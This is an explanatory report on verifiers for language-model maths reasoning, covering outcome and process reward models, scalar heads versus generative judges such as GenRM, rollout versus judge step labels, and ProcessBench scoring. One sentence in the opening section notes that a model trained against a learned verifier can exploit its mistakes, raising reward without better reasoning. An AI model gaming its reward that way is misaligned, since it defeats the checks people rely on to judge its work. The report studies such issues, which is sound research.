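# Generative judges and scalar scoring heads for verifying the reasoning of language models

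## What a verifier is and how a score or a judgement is read from a language model

A verifier is a model that assesses the reasoning or the answer of another model, or its own. Given a maths question, a language model writes a reasoning trace, a series of steps leading to an answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An early mistake can make every later step wrong, and a wrong trace often reads as smoothly as a correct one, so a verifier is needed to read the trace and estimate whether it is sound.

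Researchers usually build the verifier from a language model also, which they call its backbone, and get a judgement from it in one of two main ways. A discriminative verifier gives a score or a one-word verdict directly. A generative verifier, or generative judge, writes out its checking before giving the verdict. OpenAI researchers trained discriminative verifiers for school mathematics in 2021, and generative ones have drawn growing attention since 2024. A score takes little computing, while a written critique takes far more but can catch errors that the score misses and gives a person something to read. Researchers still disagree about how much the writing itself contributes and when it is worth the extra computing.

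### What verifiers are for

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N, in which a model (the generator) samples N solutions to the same problem, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With the same generator, a better verifier picks a correct solution more often, so researchers also use best-of-N accuracy to measure the verifier.

A verifier can also guide a search by scoring competing or unfinished traces. The system then drops those with low scores and uses its remaining compute on the others. *PRISM* (2026), for example, converts a judge's written step verdicts into a number and uses that number to weight competing traces.

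In training, the verifier supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two basic forms. For a problem $x$, reasoning steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and a final answer $y$:

$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ passes the check}\}, \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

The outcome reward is 1 or 0 for the whole attempt, so it does not show which step caused a failure. The process reward adds up a value for each step. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared learned verifiers of both types as rewards for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with outcome rewards and to 84.1% with step rewards. On the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, it rose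 from 28.6% to 31.3% with outcome rewards and to 33.0% with step rewards. A model trained directly against a learned verifier can exploit the verifier's systematic mistakes, which raises the model's reward without improving its reasoning (*VeriGate*, 2026).

The remaining use is human oversight. A person supervising a model on hard problems may be unable to redo the whole solution, but can often check a claim that a particular step is wrong. For this purpose, the location of the error matters more than an overall score.

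### One score for the solution or one for each step

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that gives one score to a whole solution. A process reward model (PRM) scores or judges each step. Both are called reward models even when nobody uses them in training.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early ORM for GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 problems released with the paper. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model as generator, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on those marks. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions per problem. On the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions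 per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall, probably because a large enough sample includes wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Marks of this kind take very little work to produce, but they give full credit to a right answer reached by bad reasoning. This happens much more often on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read model-written solutions that ended in the correct answer. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

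For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The team deliberately skewed it by mostly showing labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. Labellers stopped at the first negative step, which kept the cost down and made the comparison with outcome labels fairer.

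Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM trained on these labels solved 78.2% of a 500-problem MATH test set, more than the ORM or majority voting. On recent science and maths exam questions, with 100 samples each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The two verifiers had different training sets, so these figures do not isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of humans to label them, and the verifiers trained on step labels again did better.

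### Three readouts from one backbone

The designer of a verifier chooses whether it judges solutions or steps, and also how to read the judgement from the backbone model.

At each position in a text, the backbone computes a long list of numbers, its internal state $h$. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of $h$ with a stored list of numbers $w_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary. This gives the token's logit, $z_v = w_v \cdot h$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

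The first readout is a scalar head, a small output layer that maps $h$ to one number. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the general form for a PRM, which amounts to the following when the head is linear:

$$r = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $y$ is the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the two usual training losses are squared error and cross-entropy:

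$$L_{\text{SE}} = (r - y)^2, \qquad L_{\text{CE}} = -\,y \log r - (1 - y)\log(1 - r)$$

Cross-entropy penalizes a confident mistake much more than squared error does. But both losses have their lowest expected value when $r$ equals the probability that the label is 1. This may be why Cobbe and colleagues, who used squared error, saw a negligible difference when they tried cross-entropy. For a PRM, the loss is summed over the labelled steps. A verifier can instead be trained on pairs, to score the better step or trace above the worse one. Its scores are then meaningful only as a ranking.

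The second readout needs no new layer. The prompt ends in an instruction $I$, such as a question whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability that the backbone gives to the token "Yes". In the notation of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, for a problem $x$ and a solution $y$:

$$r_{\text{direct}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones.

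On paper this looks like a different kind of verifier, but the arithmetic is nearly the same. If only the two verdict tokens compete, the softmax reduces to

$$\frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}) = \sigma\big((w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h\big)$$

which is a scalar head with $w = w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}$ and $b = 0$. The backbone reads the solution once and computes one state, and a weighted sum of that state decides the score. What differs is mostly the starting point, since the weights for "Yes" and "No" already carry some meaning from pretraining.

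The distinction is even less clear in the early systems. The scalar head of Cobbe and colleagues has only two parameters, a gain that multiplies the logit of one special vocabulary token and a bias that shifts it. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues has no separate head. After the last token of each step, it predicts a single token that stands for positive, neutral or negative, and one pass over the solution yields all the step scores. Wang and colleagues also trained their PRM to predict one of two special tokens. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained for the ProcessBench study replaces the vocabulary layer with a two-class classifier. Many of the models that the literature calls scalar PRMs are therefore trained as classifiers, and their score is a class probability.

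The terminology can mislead readers. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) calls Lightman-style PRMs generative because they are trained with next-token prediction. But these PRMs don't write out reasons, so this report classes them as discriminative.

In the third readout the backbone first writes a critique $v$, token by token, in response to an instruction $I_{\text{CoT}}$ to verify step by step. Only then does the system read off the verdict:

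$$v \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}), \qquad r_{\text{CoT}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I)$$

The last step is still to compute a probability for "Yes", but that probability now depends on the critique as well as the solution. Each token of the critique adds a round of computation, and its result stays in the text for later rounds to use. A generative verifier can therefore check a subtraction by redoing it in the critique, whereas a discriminative verifier has to recognise the error in a single reading.

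Because the critique is a random sample, the score varies from run to run, and a critique can itself contain errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample $K$ critiques, 32 by default, and average:

$$r_{K} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v^{(i)}, I)$$

This lets a generative verifier use more compute on a hard case, whereas a scalar head returns the same number every time it runs on the same text.

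A generative verifier learns from example critiques, reinforcement learning, or both. A prompted critic is a general language model that is instructed to look for errors but has no such training. *ScalePRM* (2025) covers models that combine the design choices differently. One judges only whether the final answer is correct. Another writes only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step before its final verdict, so its text contains no checking. A third writes a rationale before each step verdict.

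### A four-step example

Suppose the problem is to find the total cost of 15 notebooks at 3 dollars each, with 20% off the notebooks and 5 dollars for delivery. The correct answer is 41 dollars. The table shows a wrong solution with the scores a discriminative PRM might give and the critique a generative judge might write. The whole example is made up for illustration.

| Step | Solution text | Score | Critique |
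|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 notebooks cost 15 × 3 = 45 dollars. | 0.95 | Correct. 15 × 3 is 45. |
| 2 | The discount is 20% of 45, or 9 dollars. | 0.92 | Correct. 0.2 × 45 is 9. |
| 3 | After the discount they cost 45 − 9 = 34 dollars. | 0.40 | Wrong. 45 − 9 is 36. |
| 4 | With delivery the total is 34 + 5 = 39 dollars. | 0.35 | The addition is right, but 34 carries over the error. The total should be 41. |

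The judge would end by naming step 3 as the first error and answering "No" when asked whether the solution is correct. Both verifiers have located the mistake, but anyone can check the judge's sentence about 45 − 9, while the score of 0.40 could mean either a spotted error or uncertainty about an unusual phrase.

To rank whole solutions, a system has to reduce the step scores to one number. The usual reductions are the minimum and the product:

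$$s_{\min} = \min_t r_t = 0.35, \qquad s_{\text{prod}} = \prod_t r_t = 0.95 \times 0.92 \times 0.40 \times 0.35 \approx 0.12$$

The minimum scores a solution by its worst step. The product is the probability that every step is correct, if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product also penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each have a product of 0.67, below the 0.72 of four steps at 0.92, even though the longer solution has the higher minimum. In practice, Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two. They got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum when they counted neutral steps as positive, and 77.4% with the product and 77.8% with the minimum when they counted them as negative.

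Written verdicts need a separate method for conversion into a score. PRISM's judge marks each step +1, 0 or −1, and the system computes the share of correct steps, counting neutral ones as half, so the notebook solution would get 2/4. The verdict on the final answer then sets the range this share is mapped into, so a solution with good steps but a rejected answer cannot score higher than one with an accepted answer.

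### Voting

Majority voting, or self-consistency, is the standard rival to a verifier when the task is to pick an answer. It samples several solutions, ignores their reasoning and takes the most common final answer. A hybrid adds up verifier scores instead of counting heads. With $a_i$ the answer of solution $S_i$ and $s(S_i)$ its score, the choice is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i = a\}\, s(S_i)$$

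Suppose five solutions to the notebook problem end in 39, 39, 39, 41 and 41, with scores of 0.12, 0.20, 0.15, 0.62 and 0.70. Majority voting returns 39. Best-of-N returns 41, and so does the weighted vote, because the scores for 41 sum to 1.32 and those for 39 sum to 0.47.

The evidence on whether the hybrid helps is mixed. Wang and colleagues, selecting from 256 solutions by the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, found that weighted voting raised accuracy from 47.0% to 48.1% on 500 MATH problems but lowered it from 93.3% to 92.5% on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain. Cobbe and colleagues used a simpler mixture, taking a vote among only the solutions that the verifier ranked highest. With 100 samples, a vote among the top three to five worked best.

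A system can also use voting to combine a verifier's judgements. When a judge writes several critiques of one solution, the system can take the most common verdict or average the probability of "Yes" as in the formula for $r_K$.

### Labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, and Wang and colleagues replaced them with an estimate. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they cut the solution off after step $i$, let a second model (the completer) finish it $N$ times, and compare the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The estimated success rate is the soft label:

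$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a^*\}$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and trained their PRM on hard labels, which fit the two-token format. They labelled about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH this way, with no human marking.

In the notebook problem, seven of eight completions from the end of step 2 might reach 41, which gives step 2 a soft label of 0.875. From the end of step 3, perhaps one in eight corrects the bad subtraction and reaches 41. Step 3 then has a soft label of 0.125 but a hard label of 1, so with hard labels a wrong step would enter the training data as a good one.

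### ProcessBench and its score

Best-of-N accuracy tests a PRM only indirectly, since it depends on the generator and is weak evidence of whether the verifier found the actual mistake. ProcessBench tests this directly. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open-source models solve problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They then used one of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to re-divide the solutions so that each paragraph held one logically complete step. The benchmark has 3,400 cases, 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 from each of the other sets.

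Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution, which could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing condition. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed. The team discarded roughly 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the hardest cases, and Zheng and colleagues accept that errors may remain in the Olympiad-level labels.

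For each case the verifier must output the index of the first wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. The answer for the notebook solution is 2. Steps after the first error do not count, because it is debatable whether a valid addition to a wrong number is itself wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a later benchmark, treats any step that depends on an earlier error as incorrect.

A generative judge can state the index of the first wrong step directly. A PRM with numerical scores needs a threshold. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5. On the notebook scores this rule gives step 3, but with a threshold of 0.3 the whole solution would pass. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold for two PRMs with scalar outputs by what did best on the GSM8K part, and kept it for the harder parts. A PRM whose scores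 shift with difficulty can therefore do worse on this test even if it ranks the steps well.

The ProcessBench score combines two accuracies. One, $A_{\text{err}}$, is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step. The other, $A_{\text{ok}}$, is the share of error-free solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean, which the literature calls F1:

$$F = \frac{2\,A_{\text{err}}\,A_{\text{ok}}}{A_{\text{err}} + A_{\text{ok}}}$$

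A lenient verifier that passes 90% of the sound solutions and locates 30% of the errors scores $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.45$, whereas the simple average of the two rates is 0.60. A verifier that passes every solution scores 0. The overall score is the simple average of the scores on the four problem sets.

The formula is symmetric, so a harsh verifier that locates 90% of the errors and wrongly rejects 70% of the sound solutions also gets 0.45. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) separates these faults into under-critical and over-critical mistakes, and adds a third case in which the verifier rejects a flawed solution but points to the wrong step. On ProcessBench, this third mistake lowers the score as much as missing the error. It would do no harm in best-of-N selection, where the system only needs to reject the solution.

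## GenRM: turning a solution score into a written check

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built the verifier GenRM (generative reward model) in 2024 for best-of-N selection. Its written checks usually go through a solution step by step, and it trains on examples of such checks, but the correctness labels and the tests apply only to the solution as a whole. The models in the experiment are now old, but several later verifiers use parts of the method.

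Cobbe and colleagues found that scalar verifiers worked well even when they were much smaller than the generator, and suggested that they might often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking carefully. Zhang and colleagues give an example of an error that a scalar verifier missed. In a GSM8K problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question asks what percentage of her time she spent editing. The solution correctly adds the times to 7.5 hours, but divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. The right answer is 1.5 / 7.5, or 20%. The scalar verifier gave this solution 0.84, probably because 12% looks like a plausible percentage. GenRM's written check identified the error, that the editing time should be in hours, and the solution's average score was 0.25.

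### The two versions

The direct version of GenRM answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" immediately after the solution. Its score is the probability of "Yes", which is the $r_{\text{direct}}$ of the previous section. Zhang and colleagues call this version generative too, because it is trained by next-token prediction, but by the definitions used here it is discriminative because it writes no reasons.

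The second version, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), writes a rationale before answering the same question, which gives the score $r_{\text{CoT}}$. The verdict can then use the results worked out in the rationale, such as converting 90 minutes to 1.5 hours.

### The training loss

Both versions learn by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the next token of example texts. For a dataset $D$ of contexts $q$ and target texts $u$, the loss is

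$$L_{\text{SFT}}(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,u) \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log p(u_t \mid q, u_{<t})\Big]$$

GenRM's full loss applies this formula to two datasets:

$$L_{\text{GenRM}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{correct}})$$

$D_{\text{verify}}$ holds solutions with their verdicts, half of them correct and half incorrect. For the direct version, the target is the single word "Yes" or "No". For GenRM-CoT, it is a rationale $v$ and then the verdict $c$, so apart from the few fixed words of the question, each example contributes

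$$-\sum_j \log p(v_j \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v_{<j}) \;-\; \log p(c \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I)$$

If the rationale has 200 tokens, the verdict is one of about 200 training targets, so most of the training teaches the model to write checks.

$D_{\text{correct}}$ holds problems with correct solutions, so the second term also trains the verifier to solve problems. The weight $\lambda$ was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for the other tasks. Removing the term ($\lambda = 0$) made both versions worse at verification on every task, but too much solution data also hurt verification. Adding written checks to a generator's training data also raised the share of problems for which at least one of its samples was correct.

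Because the verdict is an ordinary token, one model can learn to write solutions and verify them with a single loss. This is harder in designs that pass a written critique to a separate scalar head. Cobbe and colleagues had already added a solution-writing loss when training their scalar verifier in 2021, and they called it a strict improvement.

### Making and filtering the rationales

Two of the three tasks were simple word puzzles, for which a program could write perfect rationales. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues had to generate the rationales with a language model. Simply asking a model to check each solution and keeping the rationales that end in the right verdict would let in many poor ones, because a model that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time.

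Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the rationales using reference-guided grading. It saw the problem, the solution to check and a second solution that had reached the correct answer, so it could find errors by comparing the two solutions. A model also wrote the reference solutions, and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions under review, so this step needed neither human graders nor a stronger model.

The program that marks final answers sometimes rejects a correct one, and a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Because this makes the labels unreliable, Zhang and colleagues then kept the rationales for a solution only if more than half of them agreed with the program's mark. Reference-guided grading clearly improved the trained verifier, and so did training on several rationales per solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more rationales make the verifier less likely to overfit to the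 mistakes in any one.

The filter checks only verdicts, so a rationale with a false remark about a step can still enter the training data. The trained verifier also makes false remarks. In the song problem, its check also marks the addition of the three times as wrong for leaving the editing time in minutes, although the solution used 1.5 hours. The verifier is correct to reject the solution, but part of its reasoning is wrong. It would fail this case on ProcessBench because the first step it marks as wrong is sound.

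### Averaging over rationales

At test time the verifier has no reference solution, and a single rationale may miss an error or invent one. GenRM-CoT therefore samples several and averages their probabilities of "Yes", using the formula for $r_K$ in the previous section. Suppose three rationales for a flawed solution give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The first missed the error and the other two found it, and the score is

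$$r_3 = \frac{0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1}{3} = 0.4$$

Suppose a correct solution to the same problem gets scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 from three rationales, an average of 0.6. The system picks this solution when it averages all three scores, but it would have picked the flawed one, by 0.9 to 0.6, if it had sampled only the first rationale for each.

GenRM averages the probability of "Yes" across several sampled rationales. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but it can give a different result from counting verdicts. Scores of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45 average about 0.62, which favors "Yes", although two of the three verdicts are "No". Averaging helps most when the rationales make different mistakes, and more samples will not help if every rationale misreads the problem in the same way.

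Each additional rationale requires another long generation. With $N$ solutions and $M$ rationales for each, a system needs $N(1+M)$ generations per problem, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out. At the default of 32 rationales per solution, 16 solutions require 528 generations.

### Tasks, baselines and results

In the first word puzzle, the solver joins the last letters of a list of words. The verifiers were trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of six. In the second, the solver sorts a list of words alphabetically, and the verifiers were again trained on two to four words but tested on five. Gemma-2B, a small open-weight Google model, generated the solutions and was also the base model for the verifiers.

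For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions, and the verifiers were built on Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. The training set had about 7,200 problems, each with up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions. In the test, the verifiers chose among 16 solutions per problem.

GenRM had three rival verifiers, alongside ordinary majority voting over final answers:

- The scalar verifier used the same Gemma backbones and trained with cross-entropy on correct and incorrect solutions. Zhang and colleagues tuned its settings over a wide range.
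- The prompted critic had no training as a verifier. It wrote 32 rationales per solution and took the majority verdict. On GSM8K this was Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than the Gemma backbones.
- The preference-trained verifier used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of solutions to make the correct one more probable than the incorrect one. Its score for a new solution was the log-probability that the trained model gave to the whole text.

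GenRM-CoT beat all of them. On the word puzzles it nearly matched an oracle, which always picks a correct solution if the sample contains one. Conditions there were favourable, since its training rationales had no errors and the checks follow a fixed routine. On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems with a single attempt and 92.8% when the 9-billion-parameter GenRM-CoT chose among its solutions. That rise reflects both the extra attempts and a good verifier, so it doesn't measure the gain from writing out the check. The relevant comparison for that is with the scalar verifier, which GenRM-CoT consistently outperformed.

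### From school problems to harder ones

Zhang and colleagues also tested the GSM8K-trained verifiers on harder mathematics, without further training. On the competition problems in MATH, GenRM-CoT choosing among 5 solutions did as well as the scalar verifier choosing among 32. GenRM-CoT also beat majority voting, and it beat the scalar verifier at every difficulty level. When votes over answers were weighted by the verifiers' scores, the scalar verifier needed 2.5 times as many solutions as GenRM-CoT to reach the same accuracy.

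A second test used the mathematics subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and university exams. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Subject | One attempt, no verifier | Scalar verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
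| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

GenRM-CoT's lead over the scalar verifier grows from 0.5 points in elementary mathematics to 3.5 in abstract algebra. This fits the idea that writing out a check helps more as the problems move away from the training data. But the leads are small and reported without margins of error, and in every subject the scalar verifier alone achieves most of the improvement over a single attempt.

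### Which reason for the gain the experiment isolates

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why GenRM-CoT does better than a scalar verifier. It takes its verdict from the language-modelling head, the output layer over the vocabulary, and so uses what the model learned in pretraining. It can reason before giving the verdict. It can also use extra computation at test time by sampling more rationales.

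The head alone seems to matter little. Direct GenRM uses it without first writing a check, and performed about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better. This is unsurprising, because the scalar baseline also computed its score by applying a sigmoid to the logit of one vocabulary token. The comparison does not fully isolate the head's effect, since direct GenRM also trained on correct solutions and the scalar verifier's stated loss has no such term. That term helped GenRM, so the head's own contribution may be even smaller. The strongest evidence that the head helps is that direct GenRM beat the scalar verifier on the transfer to MATH at all three model sizes.

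Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, found a larger effect when they trained one model to solve problems by reinforcement learning while it also learned to verify its solutions. Reading the verdict from the probability of "Yes" gave better verification and better solving than adding a separate scalar head. This choice may therefore matter more when the same model solves and verifies.

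GenRM-CoT improves substantially on direct GenRM, but the experiment does not show that reasoning alone causes the gain. GenRM-CoT's score usually averages 32 rationales, so voting may contribute. Voting cannot explain the whole gain, because even one rationale could beat the scalar verifier on college mathematics. The training data also differ. GenRM-CoT trains on rationales written with a correct solution in view, which locate and explain errors, whereas direct GenRM trains on one-word labels. Some of the gain may come from this more detailed training data.

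The experiments cleanly isolate only the effect of sampling more rationales, because the trained verifier and the solutions stay fixed while $K$ changes. Accuracy on GSM8K rises with $K$ at all three model sizes, and two sampled rationales give higher accuracy than a single greedily decoded one. Extra sampling does not replace training, since the prompted critic also wrote 32 rationales, using a stronger model, and did worse.

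### What later work kept

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method. They had GPT-4o write rationales with the correct solution in view, then trained Llama and Qwen models on the rationales that reached the right verdict. Averaging the probability of "Yes" again worked well, as did counting the "Yes" verdicts. The trained verifier matched a prompted one with up to 16 times less computation. After training on MATH, its success rate on the harder AIME 2024 competition was nearly twice that of majority voting, although voting did better when little computation was available.

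Sareen and colleagues kept the probability of "Yes" as the score and the joint training on solving and verifying, but dropped the rationales. They found that improving one skill can weaken the other. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, putting more weight on verification raised verifier accuracy from about 50% to 80% but cut solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With another, solving accuracy peaked at a moderate weight. *FABSVer* (2026) extends joint training by having the model write a solution and its verification in a single pass.

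The training method has changed the most. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a shift from supervised fine-tuning to DPO and then to reinforcement learning. *RL Tango* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a generator together with a generative verifier that judges steps, without using step labels.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, dispute GenRM's practice of scoring solutions one at a time. They found that models often overrate plausible wrong solutions when judging them individually, and that rating solutions in pairs improved selection by up to 10%. The verifiers in that test were prompted models that gave scores from 1 to 10, so the result does not show that a trained GenRM has the same weakness. But when the researchers trained one model to both solve problems and verify solutions, pairwise verification again did better than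 judging each solution individually.

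## Qwen's step scorer, uPRM and Spark: labels from rollouts and from judges

GenRM learned from labels on whole solutions, which a program can produce by comparing final answers. A PRM needs a label for every step, and a program cannot easily check a step written in ordinary language. The two main ways to get these labels without paying people are to count the correct completions from each step (rollout labels) or to have a language model judge the steps. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that this choice strongly affects which errors the trained verifier finds.

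### What a step label measures

A rollout label estimates the chance of eventual success. For a problem $x$, steps $z_1, \dots, z_t$ and a completer $\pi$ (the model that finishes the solution), it estimates

$$V^{\pi}(x, z_{1:t}) = P_{\pi}(a = a^* \mid x, z_{1:t})$$

where $a$ is the answer the completer reaches and $a^*$ is the known answer. A judge's label estimates whether step $t$ itself is right, given the problem and the earlier steps. A judge can be wrong, but the correctness it tries to estimate does not depend on who finishes the solution, whereas $V^{\pi}$ changes with the completer.

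The same correct step can get very different rollout labels depending on the completer. Suppose a problem asks in how many ways five letters can go into five addressed envelopes so that no letter is in its own envelope. A solution begins by saying that without the restriction there are 5! = 120 arrangements. This step is correct, but the rest of the count is tricky (120 − 120 + 60 − 20 + 5 − 1 = 44), and a weak completer might fail in all eight attempts, which gives the step a rollout label of 0. With a stronger completer that succeeds in seven of eight attempts, the same step gets a soft label of 0.875.

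In the other case, the problem is to find the percentage of red marbles in a bag where 16 of the 64 marbles are red. The solution reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the two 6s. The reasoning is invalid but the fraction is correct, so nearly every completion will reach 25% and the step gets a label close to 1. A better completer cannot fix this label, but a careful judge would mark the step as wrong.

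Completers can also repair a mistake, as in the notebook example, and a single success gives the step a positive hard label. If the success rate from a step is $p$, the chance that $N$ completions give it a positive hard label is

$$P(\text{hard label} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each completion from a wrong step has probability $p = 1/8$ of reaching the correct answer, the chance that at least one does is 41% with 4 completions, 66% with 8 and 88% with 16. Extra completions prevent some correct steps in hard problems from being labelled wrong, but they also cause more wrong steps to be labelled correct. StepWiser, a later method, uses the change in success rate from one step to the next.

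### How accurate Math-Shepherd's labels were

Wang and colleagues saw this effect in Math-Shepherd, the 2023 system that made rollout labels popular. They labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared these labels with the automatic ones. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, the hard labels were 86% accurate. As they added completions, the hard labels became less accurate, which they attributed to false positives, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. Even so, verifiers trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well.

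Rollouts were still more accurate than the older automatic methods, which compared each step with a reference solution. The best of those methods reached 75.6%, while rollouts from a 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85.0%. But the completer did noticeably worse when it had not been trained on the questions it had to complete, so labels for unfamiliar problems may be less reliable.

The 86% figure also comes from school problems, which completers usually solve. For harder problems, Wang and colleagues had only indirect evidence. In best-of-N selection on MATH, their PRM beat one trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset. They attributed this to their dataset being four times larger and its solutions being more like those in the test.

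### Rollouts, judges and people compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested rollout labels at a larger scale. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models and are a different group from the GenRM researchers. They began with the Math-Shepherd recipe, using about 500,000 problems, six to eight solutions to each problem and eight completions per step. To build their discriminative PRMs, they replaced the vocabulary layer of a Qwen2.5-Math model with a head of two linear layers and read a score at the last token of each step.

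Both PRMs did slightly worse than majority voting at choosing among eight solutions. Their average accuracy over seven test sets was 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft labels, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. On ProcessBench, both scored 40.2, while the same backbone trained on PRM800K scored 56.5.

The Qwen team then labelled the same 860,000 solutions both with rollouts and with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. The judge analysed each step in writing and stopped at the first error. The table compares PRMs trained on these labels with PRMs trained on two existing datasets. The last column covers only the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, and gives the percentage in which the PRM located that step.

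| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score | Errors found behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 3.8 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 22.2 |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 26.2 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2 |

The two middle rows make the cleanest comparison, because only the labels differ. Judge labels gave a better ProcessBench score, but the advantage depended on difficulty. The PRM trained on rollout labels scored 74.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 for the one trained on judge labels, but only 19.8 against 36.1 on the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Human labels did best on the hard problems, even though the human-labelled dataset, PRM800K, covers only MATH. The solutions in PRM800K come from a different generator, so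 that row does not isolate the effect of human labelling.

On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollouts passed only 41.3% of the error-free solutions, while the one trained on judge labels passed 97.1%. The rollout-trained PRM also located fewer of the real errors, 12.7% against 24.7%. Its low pass rate suggests the failure we would expect from the letters example. In hard problems, many correct steps get low rollout labels, and a PRM that learns from them will reject sound work.

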